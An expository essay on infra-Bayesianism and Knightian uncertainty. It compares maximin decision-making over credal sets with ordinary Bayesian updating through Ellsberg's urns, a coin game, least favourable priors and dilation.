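# Infra-Bayesian Knightian uncertainty and ordinary Bayesian updating

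## The question and the concepts it needs

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and choice for agents that have no grounds for assigning a probability to everything that matters to them. Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy published it in 2020. An infra-Bayesian agent works with a set of probability distributions instead of the single one an ordinary Bayesian uses. It judges a plan by its worst expected value across the set and updates on new information with a rule made for such sets. Ordinary Bayesian updating is older and much simpler, which raises the question of how much of the infra-Bayesian treatment of uncertainty an agent can have while still updating in the ordinary way.

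### One distribution

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the ways the world might be, fixed before the evidence comes in. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. *Decision under Uncertainty*, a survey by Hill (2018), separates this view into a thesis about belief and a thesis about decision; someone could accept one and doubt the other. The belief thesis is that a rational agent has a single number between 0 and 1 for every event, and that these numbers obey the laws of probability. The decision thesis is that the agent maximizes expected utility using those numbers.

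Learning needs a rule of its own. On finding out that E is true, the agent replaces its probability for each event A by

P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

Bayesian conditioning on evidence E divides the probability of a hypothesis together with E by P(E), so P(E) must be above zero (Quaeghebeur, 2024, *Introduction to imprecise probabilities*). Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, and an agent gives probability 1/2 to "80 red, 20 black" and 1/2 to "20 red, 80 black". It draws a red ball. Before the draw, the probability of "80 red" together with a red draw was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the overall probability of a red draw was 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Its new probability for "80 red" is therefore 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If it puts the ball back, its probability of red on the next draw is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, up from 0.5.

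### No single distribution

All of this assumes that the agent had some reason to start from 1/2 and 1/2. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, as insurers do, and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with similar cases. Knightian uncertainty now means uncertainty for which the agent has no grounds to assign a single probability. Knight's own view was milder than the modern term suggests, because he thought that in practice a person facing an isolated case still turns an opinion into odds and then treats those odds like any others.

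Economists who doubt this usually start from an example of Daniel Ellsberg's. One urn holds 100 balls, red and black, in unknown proportion. A second urn holds exactly 50 of each. A bet on a colour pays 1 if the next ball drawn is that colour, and 0 otherwise. Many people prefer to bet on the second urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. Let p be such a person's probability of drawing red from the first urn. The preference about red requires p < 0.5, and the preference about black requires 1 − p < 0.5, which means p > 0.5, so no value of p fits both. A strict Bayesian has to call these people irrational, although they choose deliberately and in an orderly way. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that nobody can infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately.

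The alternative is to represent the agent's belief as a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set, and "closed" means that the set includes its own boundary. For the first urn, an agent that knows nothing about the proportion has the set of all distributions whose probability of red is anywhere from 0 to 1, inclusive. The term "credal set" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a credal set to a committee, in which each distribution is one member's opinion and the agent's belief is the committee as a whole. In a passage that the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes, Levi held that an agent may see quite clearly that its evidence makes any definite number "unwarranted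 and arbitrary", rather than having a muddled or half-formed opinion.

An agent with a set needs some way to choose. The lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value over all the distributions in the credal set:

lower expectation of f = minimum, over P in the set, of E_P[f].

An agent following the maximin rule chooses the plan whose lower expectation is highest. Hill traces the rule in economics to a 1989 paper by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. For the unknown urn, a bet on either colour has lower expectation 0, because the set includes a distribution on which that colour never comes up. For the 50–50 urn, either bet is worth 0.5. A maximin agent therefore prefers the 50–50 urn for either colour, which is the pattern Ellsberg described.

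If the agent learns that the unknown urn holds at most 25 red balls, its credal set shrinks to the distributions on which the probability of red is between 0 and 0.25. A bet on red still has lower expectation 0, but a bet on black now has lower expectation 0.75, so the agent would take it over either bet on the 50–50 urn. The agent has used all the information it was given without having to specify where between 0 and 25 the number of red balls lies.

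The rule compares bets by their worst expected value, not their worst single outcome. Every bet in the example can lose, so an agent that compared worst outcomes would value them all at 0 and have no preference. The difference also matters if the agent can toss its own fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. Whatever the probability p of red in the unknown urn, the expected value of betting this way is 0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5. A maximin agent therefore values each bet alone at 0 but the coin toss between them at 0.5, because the distribution that is worst for one bet is best for the other. A Bayesian agent never gains by randomizing like this, since the value of the toss is the average of the values of the two bets.

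One objection is that the rule is too cautious. An agent with the full set for the unknown urn would rather bet on black from an urn with 1 black ball and 99 white ones, because the lowest probability of black is 0.01 for that urn and 0 for the unknown one. Hill, who reports this objection, answers that it assumes the credal set must match the available information exactly. Nobody asks that of a Bayesian, whose single prior always goes beyond the information, and an agent whose set runs only from 0.4 to 0.6 would bet on the unknown urn. But the agent might use the narrower set because it believes something more about the urn, or because it minds uncertainty less. Hill cites a theorem showing that, of two maximin agents with the same utilities, the more uncertainty-averse is the one whose set contains the other's. So the set seems to reflect both the agent's beliefs and its aversion to uncertainty.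 This is awkward for any theory of updating, since evidence should change an agent's beliefs, but it is much less clear that evidence should change the agent's aversion to uncertainty. In 2018, Hill judged that work on updating sets had not yet dealt with this problem.

### A mixture is not a set

Considering two distributions possible is different from giving each of them probability 1/2, though the two are easy to confuse. A mixture is a single distribution, the weighted average of several others. In the conditioning example, the two urns have 80 and 20 red balls. Their equal mixture gives red a probability of 0.5, so bets on red and on black are each worth 0.5, and the agent is indifferent between this urn and one that it knows to be 50–50. The smallest credal set that contains both distributions covers every probability of red from 0.2 to 0.8, including the equal mixture. Under this set,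 bets on red and on black each have a lower expectation of 0.2, so a maximin agent would take a sure payment of 0.3 over either bet, while an agent with the mixture would turn that payment down.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implemented both operations in a working program. Their "classical mixture" is a weighted average of the components. Their "Knightian mixture" is the union of the components, without weights, and the agent evaluates a plan by its outcome under the worst component. The operations can be nested, so an agent can put ordinary probabilities on several hypotheses, each of which is itself a set.

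A Bayesian can fairly reply that the mixture does distinguish the doubtful urn from the 50–50 one. After one red draw, the probability of red rises to 0.68 in the doubtful urn but stays at 0.5 in the 50–50 urn. Hill grants this and adds that the difference doesn't affect the first bet, which is worth the same on either urn. In Ellsberg's example, the two camps disagree mostly about whether a rational agent should treat the urns differently on that first bet.

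### Plans, hypotheses and the origin of the theory

Two further notions concern agents that act over time. The first is dynamic consistency: the plan that the agent judges best beforehand is still the one it judges best after each observation. Bayesian agents have this property more or less for free. For any event E that the agent might observe, the expected value of a plan equals

P(E) × (expected value given E) + P(not E) × (expected value given not E).

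Changing what the agent would do after E alters only the first term of the expectation, so any change that looks better after E also looked better at the start, provided E had nonzero probability. A lower expectation does not split into separate terms this way. The distribution that is worst for the whole plan may not be worst for the part that follows E, so an agent that recomputes the minimum after each observation may want to depart from its own plan. According to Hill, arguments about what happens to agents over time are the main area of dispute between Bayesians and their critics.

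Realizability is the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. A Bayesian learner also needs its prior to give that hypothesis nonzero probability. If the urn holds 50 red balls, the agent with the two urn hypotheses will never come to believe it, however many draws it sees, because "50 red" started with probability zero and conditioning never raises a zero. Adding more hypotheses fixes this for an urn, but not for an agent whose environment is the whole world, including the agent itself.

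Infra-Bayesianism came from this problem. In AXRP's podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy described it as a theory for analysing reinforcement learning (programs that learn by acting and collecting rewards) when one cannot assume that the environment is among the program's hypotheses. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which opens the 2020 series by Diffractor (Appel) and Kosoy, is written with AI alignment in mind and treats realizability as usually only a toy model. They propose that an agent that cannot learn the true environment may still learn some property of it. If the world is an endless sequence of bits, the property might be that every other bit is 0. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all distributions with that property, which leaves the remaining bits unconstrained. Credal sets and maximin already existed. Appel and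 Kosoy added a theory of learning built on them and an update rule that restores dynamic consistency by keeping track of off-branch value, the expected value that a plan would have earned in the outcomes the observation has ruled out. By their own account, Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote everything up and fleshed out the proof sketches.

The question of what a Bayesian can keep divides into three: whether the agent can keep the sets without putting weights on their members, whether it can keep the worst-case choice, and whether it can keep Bayes's rule as its way of learning. The answers can differ. An agent might hold a single prior, chosen with the worst case in mind, and hope to act as a maximin agent would. Another might hold a set and condition every distribution in it by Bayes's rule, losing some dynamic consistency. The infra-Bayesian keeps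 the sets and the worst-case choice but gives up Bayes's rule, except when the set has only one member and the infra-Bayesian update coincides with Bayes's rule. An agent can also use ordinary probabilities for some of what it is unsure about and worst cases for the rest.

### The coin game

Diffractor and Vanessa use a small game to show where these agents differ. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward that depends on which of two environments it is in. In COPY, the reward is 1 if the agent says what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the reward is 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin shows heads, the reward is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

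| Coin shows | Agent says | Reward in COPY | Reward in REVERSE HEADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | "heads" | 1 | 0 |
| heads | "tails" | 0 | 1 |
| tails | "heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| tails | "tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of the two environments it is in. It knows the coin is fair, so the toss is ordinary risk, but it has no grounds for assigning any probability to being in COPY.

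Before the toss, the agent can choose among four deterministic plans. Each outcome of the toss contributes half its reward to a plan's expected value. For example, always saying "tails" has an expected value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS.

| Plan | Expected value in COPY | Expected value in REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
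| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The credal set contains the two environments and all their mixtures. Including the mixtures does not change the last column, because a plan's expected reward under a mixture always lies between its expected rewards in the two environments. The best plan under the maximin rule is to say "tails" every time, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5 and gives more than that in REVERSE HEADS. Even without the table, it is clear that the agent should say "tails" when the coin shows tails, since this gains something in COPY and loses nothing in REVERSE HEADS. The hard part is deciding what to say on heads. Comparing the worst individual outcomes would not help with either choice, because all four plans can end in a reward of 0.

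If the agent may randomize, it can do better, for the same reason that tossing a coin helped with the unknown urn. Suppose it always says "tails" on tails and says "heads" on heads with probability q. Its expected value is then 0.5 + 0.5q in COPY and 0.5 × (1 − q) + 0.25 = 0.75 − 0.5q in REVERSE HEADS. The first rises with q and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at q = 1/4, where both are 0.625. Sometimes saying "heads" on tails would only lower the value in COPY, so 0.625 is the most any plan can guarantee.

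Diffractor and Vanessa use only deterministic plans, so the relevant figure for their agent is 0.5. One of their reasons is that a randomized plan assumes the agent has random bits that the rest of the environment cannot read or tamper with. They instead treat any random number generator the agent uses as part of the environment, so it may be biased or insecure. An agent with private, trustworthy randomness can aim for 0.625.

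All of these values are for plans made before the toss. A problem arises once the coin comes up heads. Heads had the same probability in both environments, so seeing it favours neither, and each of the two words now earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other.

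## The view that one prior is enough

The coin game is hard only for an agent that won't put a probability on being in COPY. If it gives COPY a weight w and REVERSE HEADS a weight 1 − w, it faces an ordinary gamble and can pick the plan with the highest expected value. The same step works for any credal set: put a prior over the members, replace the set with their mixture, and condition the mixture on whatever the agent observes. If the members are P₁ to Pₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ, the mixture gives an event A the probability

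P(A) = w₁ P₁(A) + … + wₙ Pₙ(A).

With a single prior, the agent has no set left to minimize over and needs no new update rule, but it may still learn badly if every member of the original set is false.

The AI researcher Nate Soares defended this position in a series of blog posts in 2014. One of his examples is a tennis match in which one player would beat the other 99 times out of 100, but the agent has no idea which of them is better. With even weights, the agent gives each player a probability of 0.5 of winning. It gives the same probability to heads on a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. As with the doubtful urn, the two cases differ only after an observation. If the agent sees one player win a game, its probability that she wins the next one rises to about 0.98. If it sees the coin land heads, its probability of another head rises only to about 0.507, assuming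 it started with uniform weights between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent has a strong reason to watch a game before betting on the tennis, but almost no reason to watch a toss before betting on the coin. Soares thinks that much of the advice associated with Knightian uncertainty, such as widening one's error bars and looking for more information before deciding, is good advice that a Bayesian can already follow.

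### Sir Percy and the suspicious Bayesian

Soares's opponent in the posts, whom he calls Sir Percy, follows the maximin rule. Sir Percy will say only that the coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. He refuses to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1.10 on heads, because at a chance of 0.4 he would lose 6 cents on average. He refuses the matching ticket on tails for the same reason. But he buys both together, since the pair costs $1 and always pays $1.10. No single probability of heads would lead him to refuse each ticket on its own, because refusing the first requires a probability of at most about 0.455 and refusing the second requires at least about 0.545.

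Soares (2014), in *Knightian uncertainty: Bayesian agents and the MMEU rule*, answers with two invented agents that maximize expected utility and still choose as Sir Percy does. (MMEU, short for "maximizing minimum expected utility", is his name for the maximin rule.) Paranoid Perry believes that nature settles the coin's weighting after he has chosen a bet, and always to his disadvantage. Cautious Caul believes that every possible weighting is real in some part of the world, and cares only about the part with the worst odds. A Bayesian can have Sir Percy's preferences, but apparently only by believing or wanting something strange. Soares concludes that the maximin rule is itself strange, but this inference fails if a more sensible Bayesian would make the same choices.

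One candidate is a Bayesian who doesn't trust the seller. People usually offer bets because they expect to win them. Suppose that when Sir Percy is offered the heads ticket, he gives probability s to the possibility that the seller knows the chance of heads is 0.4 and is offering the ticket for that reason. Otherwise he thinks heads and tails equally likely. His probability of heads is then 0.5 − 0.1s, which is too low for him to buy the ticket if s exceeds about 0.455. So an ordinary Bayesian refuses either ticket alone if he thinks the chance that the seller is exploiting inside knowledge is nearly even, but he buys the pair, because inside knowledge can't help the seller there. Kadane's *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation* (1992) offered scepticism as an explanation of Ellsberg's choices well before Soares wrote.

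An agent that can choose which side of a bet to take has little reason for suspicion. In one of Soares's dialogues, a bookie offers Perry odds of 2 to 1 on whichever tennis player Perry prefers. A Bayesian with even weights expects to gain 50 cents for each dollar staked. Perry refuses because it is convinced that whichever player it names will be the weaker one, and so expects to lose 97 cents. Perry's refusal looks absurd, but a maximin agent need not refuse. As with the unknown urn, it can toss a fair coin to choose, and its expected gain is then 50 cents whichever player is better, provided that nothing in the environment can respond to the toss. Similarly, someone who can freely choose the colour after another person has filled Ellsberg's unknown urn has little to be suspicious about. If the bettor still prefers the 50–50 urn, something other than suspicion must explain the preference.

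Soares also argues, in *Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule* (2014), that the rule doesn't provide the caution that makes it attractive. He imagines two boxes, each with a drawer A and a drawer B. The agent faces one of the boxes without knowing which. Drawer B wins either $2 or $10, depending on the box. In the worse box, drawer A contains a gamble that loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100, but its rare prize is so large that its expected value is higher than drawer B's. A maximin agent plans for the worse box and therefore opens drawer A. Soares would instead prevent recklessness by including the pain of a ruinous loss in the utilities, so that an expected-utility maximizer avoids such gambles without a special rule.

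The example is less damaging than it looks. A Bayesian who knew it was facing the worse box, and who valued dollars at face value, would open drawer A too, and a maximin agent can also adjust its utilities. Soares's second complaint is harder to answer. The maximin agent assumes the worst about which box it faces but accepts the odds on the gamble inside. Soares sees no principled reason to treat these differently, since the agent knows neither which box it has nor how the gamble will turn out. Someone who uses a credal set has to explain why they assign probabilities to some unknowns and not others. They can reply that they had a good reason for one number and not for the other, but how good a reason is is a matter of degree.

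### Ellsberg's choices

Preferring the 50–50 urn for both colours conflicts with any single prior. According to Hill, the principle at stake is the sure-thing principle, which says that a preference between two acts should not depend on what they yield in cases where they yield the same thing. Suppose one ball is drawn from each urn. If both balls have the same colour, a bet on red pays the same on either urn, so only the cases with different colours should matter. Someone who prefers the 50–50 urn for red must then give more weight to "50–50 urn red, unknown urn black" than to the reverse. But a bet on black wins on the unknown urn in the first case and on the 50–50 urn in the second, so the same person should prefer the unknown urn for black. Ellsberg's subjects prefer the 50–50 urn for black as well.

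For a Bayesian, this shows that the subjects are making a mistake. A defender of credal sets can reply that the principle discards information about how the probabilities combine. "Both red" and "50–50 urn red, unknown urn black" each have an unknown probability, but the two add up to exactly 1/2. That is why the bet on the 50–50 urn is safe, and anyone who ignores the cases where the colours match misses this. Neither side seems able to show which consideration should win without assuming the principle or its denial.

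Another Bayesian reply is to accept the choices but redescribe what people are choosing. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, call this the redefinition strategy and discuss the philosopher Richard Bradley's version for Ellsberg's case. In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, Bradley proposes that people value chances themselves, and that an increase in the chance of something good is often worth more when the chance is low than when it is high. Suppose, for example, that a chance p of winning is worth the square root of p. A known chance of 1/2 is then worth about 0.71. If the unknown urn is equally likely to be all red or all black, a bet on it is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The agent therefore prefers the 50–50 urn for a bet on either colour, using only one prior.

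This way of keeping a single prior has drawbacks. The agent can no longer replace the set with the average of its members, because it now values a 50% probability of a certain win less than a known 50% chance of winning. It has to remember how its weights are spread over the possible urns. Describing outcomes finely enough may also make almost any pattern of choice consistent with expected utility, in which case the theory no longer rules much out. Still, the agent keeps one prior and updates it by Bayes's rule, so Ellsberg's choices alone cannot show that a rational agent needs a credal set.

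### Where the prior comes from

Itzhak Gilboa, co-author of the 1989 paper on the maximin rule, objects to the prior itself. Gilboa (2014), in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm*, asks the reader to imagine seeing a campus poster for a talk on "Arbodytes and Cyclophines" and to give the probability that all Arbodytes are Cyclophines. The words could belong to microbiology, mathematics or ancient history. A reader who answers 1/2 because they know nothing would, by the same reasoning, also give 1/2 to all Cyclophines being Arbodytes and 1/2 to the two groups having no members in common, and these answers do not fit together well. Considering each possible department separately would only require the reader to make up more numbers.

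The usual advice is to base a prior on experience. According to Gilboa, this works for a familiar kind of coin but fails for large questions. If the possible states of the world describe the whole of history, they include the agent's past experience, so the prior has to come before all of that experience and can't be based on it. Jon Elster made a similar complaint about a more concrete question. *'We simply do not know'* reports that he thought a political scientist could certainly be induced to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would consider acting on it.

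Gilboa finds Bayes's rule compelling as a way to learn once an agent has a prior, and mainly criticizes the demand that a rational agent have one. He separates two standards of rationality. A decision is objectively rational if the agent can be convinced that it is right, and subjectively rational if the agent cannot be convinced that it is wrong. If one person gives an event probability 0.6 and another gives it 0.4, and neither can persuade the other, then neither number is objectively rational, though both may be subjectively rational. But the first person may feel uneasy about keeping exactly 0.6 without being able to say why, and Gilboa thinks this unease can reasonably extend to the Bayesian method as a whole.

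A Bayesian can reply that in cases like repeated tosses of a coin, a prior that leaves every possibility open has little influence after enough data, though this doesn't help with a decision that the agent faces once, before any data arrive. Soares adds that declining to bet is also a choice, so an agent that refuses to name a probability must still weigh its options somehow. Credal sets also require arbitrary choices, because a range from 0.4 to 0.6 takes two numbers where a prior takes one. An agent can avoid choosing the endpoints by admitting every distribution, but then it will value almost every uncertain bet at its worst possible payoff. Gilboa accepts that there is a trade-off, and thinks some people will reasonably prefer a method with weaker consistency requirements if it forces fewer arbitrary choices on them. That seems right, but it is an argument for tolerating credal sets and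 gives no particular support to judging plans by the worst distribution in the set.

### A prior chosen for the worst case

An agent that already accepts a credal set can also avoid much of the arbitrariness of choosing a single prior by adopting the least favourable one in the set. For each prior, there is a highest expected value that any plan can achieve, and the least favourable prior is the one for which this value is lowest. After adopting it, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

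In the coin game, only the two deterministic plans that say "tails" on tails are worth considering. With weight w on COPY, always saying "tails" has expected value 0.5w + 0.75(1 − w) = 0.75 − 0.25w. Saying what the coin shows has expected value w + 0.25(1 − w) = 0.25 + 0.75w.

| Weight on COPY | Always say "tails" | Say what the coin shows | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
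| 1/4 | 0.6875 | 0.4375 | 0.6875 |
| 1/2 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 3/4 | 0.5625 | 0.8125 | 0.8125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Always saying "tails" is best when w is below 1/2, and matching the coin is best when w is above it. The best achievable value is lowest at w = 1/2, where it is 0.625. A maximin agent can guarantee exactly this value by saying "heads" a quarter of the time when the coin shows heads.

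The match is an instance of the minimax theorem. For any set of distributions and any collection of plans, the best guarantee a maximin agent can get is never higher than the Bayesian's value under the least favourable prior. Under the right conditions the two are equal:

max over plans of (min over P of E_P[plan]) = min over P of (max over plans of E_P[plan]).

In the simplest version, there are finitely many outcomes and deterministic plans, payoffs are bounded, the agent may randomize among its plans, and the set of distributions is convex and compact. (With finitely many outcomes, any closed set of distributions is compact.) John von Neumann proved the original theorem for two-player games in 1928, and Abraham Wald later built a general theory of statistical decisions around the same idea. In *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, Grünwald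 and Dawid (2004) show that when a plan and a distribution form a saddle-point, meaning each is the best answer to the other, the worst-case plan is Bayes-optimal under that distribution, which belongs to the credal set.

Convexity matters here because the least favourable prior is a mixture, with weight 1/2 on COPY and 1/2 on REVERSE HEADS. Without mixtures, the set would contain no distribution that makes the maximin plan optimal, although the plans' lower expectations would be the same.

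The link to Bayes-optimality also provides a general test for maximin plans. The statistics text *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* proves that a plan is maximin if it is Bayes-optimal under some prior and earns the same in every environment. If another plan had a higher worst-case payoff, it would earn more in every environment, and therefore more on average under that prior, so the first plan could not be Bayes-optimal. The maximin plan in the coin game passes the test because it earns the same in both environments and is Bayes-optimal at w = 1/2.

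This gives Sir Percy a much more sensible Bayesian double than Perry or Caul. Someone who thinks COPY and REVERSE HEADS are equally likely has no grudge against nature and doesn't expect the environment to change in response to their choices. Grünwald and Dawid explicitly assume that nature takes no account of what the agent does. Perry's adversary moves after seeing Perry's plan, but under the theorem's conditions this gives it no advantage as long as it cannot see the result of the agent's randomizing.

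The alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested that infra-Bayesianism as a whole might be understood this way. In *$500 Bounty/Contest*, Wentworth (2023) described an infra-Bayesian agent as an ordinary Bayesian that models its situation as a zero-sum game, in which an adversary picks the environment and can randomize among its options. He offered a prize for a translation of the theory's main results into these terms. No entry did exactly that, he reported in *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra-Bayes*, but he paid three quarters of the prize for a non-technical introduction by David Matolcsi. The game is a fair description of how a maximin agent chooses a complete plan before it has seen anything, but it does not by itself provide a rule for updating after an observation.

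With infinitely many possibilities, a least favourable prior may not exist. Suppose someone is estimating an average that could be any real number, from measurements with normally distributed errors. Any prior favours some region of the number line, and a wider prior is always less favourable. Statisticians then use a sequence of priors whose best achievable losses approach the worst-case optimum. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) calls this a least favourable sequence. Another option is to relax the laws of probability so that probabilities have to add up for finitely many events but not for infinitely many. According to *What finite additivity can add to decision theory*, every decision problem whose losses are bounded below has a least favourable prior of this kind, and every worst-case optimum is Bayes-optimal under it.

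### What the prior leaves undecided

A Bayesian with w = 1/2 has no reason to choose the maximin plan over many others. If it says "tails" on tails and says "heads" on heads with probability q, its expected value is

0.75 − 0.25w + q(w − 0.5),

which is 0.625 for every q when w = 1/2. Saying "heads" a quarter of the time is optimal, but so is always saying it or never saying it. These plans look identical to the Bayesian, although their guarantees differ: 0.625 at q = 1/4, 0.5 at q = 0 and 0.25 at q = 1.

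Ties like this are common at a least favourable prior, because that prior often lies where the best plan changes from one to another. The same statistics text gives an example with two urns, the first holding 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls and the second 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone draws a ball from one of them, and the agent must guess which. It loses 10 if it wrongly names the second urn and 6 if it wrongly names the first. The least favourable prior gives the first urn probability 6/11. Under that prior the agent should name the first urn on green and the second on red, but on blue either answer is equally good. To minimise its worst-case expected loss, the agent must name the first urn on blue with probability 9/22. Its expected loss is then 24/11, or about 2.18, whichever urn the ball came from. If it always names the second urn on blue, its expected loss is 3 when the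 ball came from the first.

The agent also cannot always work out how to break the tie from its beliefs after an observation. If the reward for tails in REVERSE HEADS were 1 instead of 0.5, the least favourable prior would still have w = 1/2, but the maximin agent should say "heads" half of the time after the coin lands heads, rather than a quarter of the time. After heads, a Bayesian's probability of being in COPY is 1/2 in both versions of the game, and each word has an expected reward of 0.5. The right frequency depends on what the agent would have earned on tails. To follow the maximin plan, the Bayesian has to remember the plan or keep a record of the rewards it can no longer get. Adding some pessimism to its posterior instead would make it a different kind of agent.

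When there is a unique Bayes-optimal plan under the least favourable prior, it is also the unique maximin plan. One example is estimating a coin's chance of heads from n tosses, if the agent's loss is its squared error. The least favourable prior is Beta(√n/2, √n/2), which is flat when n = 4 and becomes more concentrated around 1/2 as n grows. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the agent's estimate is 65/110, or about 0.59. With enough tosses, the estimate approaches the true chance. This agent treats the coin as fixed and learns about it, so it is a counterexample to Soares's complaint that maximin agents must play defensively forever, however favourable their environment turns out to be.

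But the prior in this example is an odd thing to call a belief, because it depends on how many tosses are to come. With 100 tosses to come, the agent starts as if it had held a flat prior and already seen four heads and four tails. With only four, it starts with the flat prior, even though it knows no more about the coin in one case than in the other. If it worked out a new least favourable prior when four of its 100 tosses remained, and still allowed every possible chance of heads, it would go back to the flat prior and throw away everything it had learned from the first 96. Grünwald and Dawid warn that the conflict between maximum-entropy methods and Bayesian updating, which critics had already pointed out, carries over to their more general theory. An agent that wants to use both the least favourable prior and Bayes's rule therefore has to choose its prior once, for the whole plan, and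 condition it from then on.

The prior also changes with the payoffs. If COPY paid 2 instead of 1 for saying "heads" on heads, the least favourable weight on COPY would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, although the agent would have learned nothing about which environment it was in. The prior also depends on which tickets Sir Percy is offered. If he can only buy or refuse the heads ticket, any probability of heads from 0.4 to about 0.455 is least favourable. If he can only buy or refuse the tails ticket, the range is from about 0.545 to 0.6. If he can buy at most one of the two tickets, the least favourable probability is exactly 0.5. Each of these decisions has a Bayesian explanation, but no single prior explains all of them. So the minimax theorem doesn't contradict the argument from Ellsberg's choices, which also compares what a person does in several decisions. A Bayesian could avoid this problem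 by treating every decision it will ever face as part of one plan with one least favourable prior, but that calculation would be too large for most agents.

All of this assumes that the agent can randomize. If it cannot, its best guarantee in the coin game drops to 0.5, while the Bayesian value under the least favourable prior remains 0.625. Always saying "tails" is still optimal under that prior, but in other decisions the deterministic maximin choice is not optimal under any prior. For example, suppose Sir Percy can take the heads ticket, the tails ticket or neither. If he has a separate fair coin that nobody can predict, he can use it to pick a ticket and expect to gain 5 cents whatever the weighting. Without that coin he takes neither ticket, whereas a Bayesian, whatever its probability of heads, expects to gain at least 5 cents from one ticket or the other.

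## The view that every distribution in the set should be updated by Bayes's rule

An agent that refuses to choose a single prior can still learn by Bayes's rule, if it applies the rule to every distribution in its credal set. This is element-by-element updating, which economists usually call full Bayesian updating and statisticians the generalized Bayes rule. On learning E, the agent drops any distribution that gave E probability zero and conditions each of the others on E. The updated lower expectation of a quantity f is then

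lower expectation of f given E = minimum, over P in the set with P(E) > 0, of E_P[f given E].

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats applying Bayes's rule to each distribution in a set as the standard way to update the set. The survey *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) describes the same procedure for statisticians who use a set of priors because they cannot specify a single one accurately.

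The doubtful urn holds either 80 or 20 red balls out of 100. If the agent's probability for "80 red" ranges from 0.25 to 0.75 and it draws a red ball, the lower figure rises to 0.2 / 0.35, or about 0.57, and the upper one to 0.6 / 0.65, or about 0.92. If the agent puts the ball back, its probability of red on the next draw goes from a range of 0.35–0.65 to about 0.54–0.75. The range has moved up, as it should after a red draw, and it has narrowed, so the agent is less unsure. The agent only had to update the two distributions at the ends of the range, because conditioning a mixture gives a mixture of the conditioned components.

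The main argument for the rule comes from the picture of a credal set as a committee, which the philosopher James Joyce credits to Adam Elga. Someone who held just one member's opinion ought to condition it on E, and it is hard to see why holding several opinions at once should change what any of them implies about E. Levi similarly thought that one person can be in conflict the way a group can. But the argument is about belief, so it is weaker if the size of the set partly reflects the agent's aversion to uncertainty, because some of the distributions may then not be opinions.

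Peter Walley, whose 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* is the standard work on the subject, also argued for this view. He interpreted lower and upper probabilities as the rates at which an agent is prepared to bet. Roughly, such rates are coherent if no combination of the bets guarantees a loss and the rates do not contradict one another in subtler ways. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, cites Walley's theorem that if an agent starts from a class of ordinary Bayesian models and updates each prior by Bayes's rule, the lower bounds before and after the update are coherent together. This coherence constrains how the agent updates, but it does not guarantee dynamic consistency.

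### Dilation

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, a second coin whose chance of heads, b, could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent sees neither coin and learns only whether they match. For a given b,

P(fair coin heads, and match) = 0.5 × b

P(fair coin tails, and match) = 0.5 × (1 − b).

These add up to 0.5, so the probability that the fair coin landed heads, given a match, is 0.5b / 0.5 = b. Given a mismatch, it is 1 − b. Before the announcement, every distribution in the set gave the fair coin a 1/2 probability of heads. Afterwards, their probabilities of heads cover every value from 0 to 1, whichever announcement the agent hears.

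This is called dilation, where the agent's range of probabilities for an event widens no matter what it observes. Pedersen and Wheeler write in *Demystifying Dilation* that Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld noticed it in reaction to a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, and that Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study in 1993. Good had shown that an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free information before it decides. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994), Wasserman and Seidenfeld point out that dilation conflicts with this result.

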